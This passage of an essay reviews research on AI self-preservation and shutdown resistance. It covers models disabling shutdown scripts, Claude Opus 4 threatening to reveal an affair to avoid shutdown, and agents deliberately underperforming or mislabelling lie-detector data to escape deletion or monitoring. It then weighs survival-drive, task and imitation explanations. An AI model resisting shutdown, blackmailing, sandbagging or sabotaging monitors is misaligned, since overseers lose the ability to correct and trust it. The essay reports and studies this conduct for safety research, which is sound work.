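Drexler says the convergence arguments are correct when their conditions hold. He objects to people applying them to any intelligent system, including one that can reason about goals without acting on any of its own.

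### Switching models off

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message that the machine would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown.

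Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Without advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the others it tried things such as submitting its answers early, saving its results or reading the shutdown script. When the researchers told it beforehand that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, its compliance rate rose to 84%.

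The model's written reasoning suggested that it still resisted because the user had asked it both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which mattered more. The researchers therefore told it that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and a newer one would replace it. The same instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

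In another version, the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. This result is the most informative, because a system that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the work as during it.

The models may also have treated the test as a puzzle. In the version with the advance warning, Gemini did not comply in some runs, and in 89% of those it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a player hears that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

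Palisade's follow-up work found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always eliminate it. Thorstad summarises tests on thirteen models, in which the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own set-up, where they worked less well than the team's instructions. Behaviour that depends so heavily on wording is poor evidence of a strong survival drive, though it is consistent with a mild one.

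### A goal for the session or a goal of its own

One reader of the DeepMind study thought it missed the point, because the models had inferred that staying on would help with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts. On this reader's view, the models complied because they gave even higher priority to following explicit instructions. The reader's concern was that developers can forbid one undesirable shortcut in a prompt, but a capable system will find others they didn't anticipate.

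One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing a goal that a model adopts because someone assigns it from a goal that the model carries from one context to the next. A model with an assigned task may resist shutdown in a given situation because shutdown would stop it from finishing. The researcher called such a system a powerful and dangerous tool, and called a system with lasting goals a dangerous agent in its own right. If users can set a model's goal for each session, they can also set limits that take precedence over that goal.

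The reader answered that the danger does not require lasting goals. If an AI received a completely different goal every morning, and running longer and having more resources helped with nearly all of them, it would work this out again each day and behave much as if it had wanted power all along.

The researcher and the reader seem to be answering different questions. The researcher's distinction settles whether a model has a survival drive, and a model that lets itself be wiped as soon as it has finished its arithmetic problems does not appear to have one. But the reader has the better case on whether it is safe to give the model a large, open-ended task. The reader also asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have prevented the resistance. The researcher thought not, because the model would not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Limits that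 work only when they name the behaviour in advance give little protection against shortcuts nobody has foreseen.

They also disagree about what will happen next. The reader expects training on long tasks to make such reasoning stronger and harder to override, while the researcher expects more capable models to be better at understanding limits written in ordinary language.

### More tests, and more explanations

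In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It made the threat 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or a model already playing the villain may tend to treat the story as real.

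Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided such dramatic scenarios by testing whether a model's advice changed with its role. They showed the model the scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. They counted self-preservation when the model recommended keeping the old system while playing that system, but recommended switching while playing the replacement.

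Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and were highest when the two systems had nearly equal scores. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the new one. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, from 85.6% to 41.6% in one small model.

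The inconsistency is real, but "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for it. In each case, the "self" was a role the experimenters had just assigned. A model could side with whichever role it is playing without any lasting attachment to it, as a barrister does with a client. Such a model would get the same score as one that wants to survive.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tests what models do as well as what they say. It ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves a decision about an AI agent to the agent itself. For example, a hospital's AI may have to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. The study defines self-preservation by behaviour alone, as anything that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It found self-preservation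 in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power (69% of episodes). Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this. But the rates do not simply rise with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest, at 61%. In 43% of the cases counted as resistance, Haiku had handed the decision back to the person, which could equally have been politeness.

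Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences to find out what the agents were protecting. Some results suggest that agents protect themselves. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers in a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion and replacement, and in 5% when it would not. When labelling data for a lie detector, agents mislabelled deceptive examples in 21% of episodes if the detector would monitor them, but in 7% if it would monitor another AI or a human employee.

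Other comparisons suggest that agents also resist for reasons besides self-preservation. When a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent resisted in 10% of episodes. It resisted in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. In a cost-cutting scenario, agents resisted in 51% of episodes when the cut would remove them and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool, and a survival drive cannot explain their resistance to losing the tool.

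Imitation could account for part of this. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained further on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, the model says that it is not biologically alive but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The trained models then argued for their own continuation in longer conversations that were not in their training data. This shows that text alone can teach a model to behave as if it wanted to survive, but the experiment does not measure how much of that behaviour in ordinary models comes from the human writing they learned from.

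Some models also protect other models from shutdown. University of California researchers who studied this suggested that the models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Imitation seems at least as good an explanation of this behaviour as a drive for self-preservation, which would not obviously extend to another system.

### Telling a drive from its rivals

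A survival drive, the pursuit of a task and the imitation of a character can all lead a model to disable the same shutdown script. They make different predictions once an experimenter changes the situation:

| What the experimenter changes | A survival drive | Pursuit of the assigned task | Imitation of a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is complete | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Depends on the story |
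| A reliable replacement can finish the task | Resistance continues | Resistance falls | Depends on the story |
| The threat is to an ordinary tool that the task needs | Little resistance | As much resistance as before | Depends on whether the character would care |
| The model plays a different role, with the same facts | The model still protects itself | Little change | The model protects whoever it is playing |
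| Training leaves out text about machines or people that fight to survive | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

The DeepMind experiment supports the task explanation on the first row, and the coding agent with the clinic's notes shows how much difference other people's needs can make. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of episodes to 3%, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left those that cited the agent's own fate unchanged. The resistance therefore probably has more than one explanation.

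Even a model that protects itself in all of these tests might be doing so to serve another goal, perhaps a distant one that nobody has found. To show that it valued survival for its own sake, researchers would have to identify its other goals and test it where survival served none of them. A model that has learned what graders reward might also behave well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested. But in *SurvAIval*, two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation.

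Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which grades the evidence and does not estimate probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. *SurvAIval* is newer and broader, but its episodes last at most 20 turns, and the simulated person stops replying once the decision is up to the agent. Soares's prediction is about systems that have spent weeks steering a project past one obstacle after another, so a test would need to interrupt such a system.
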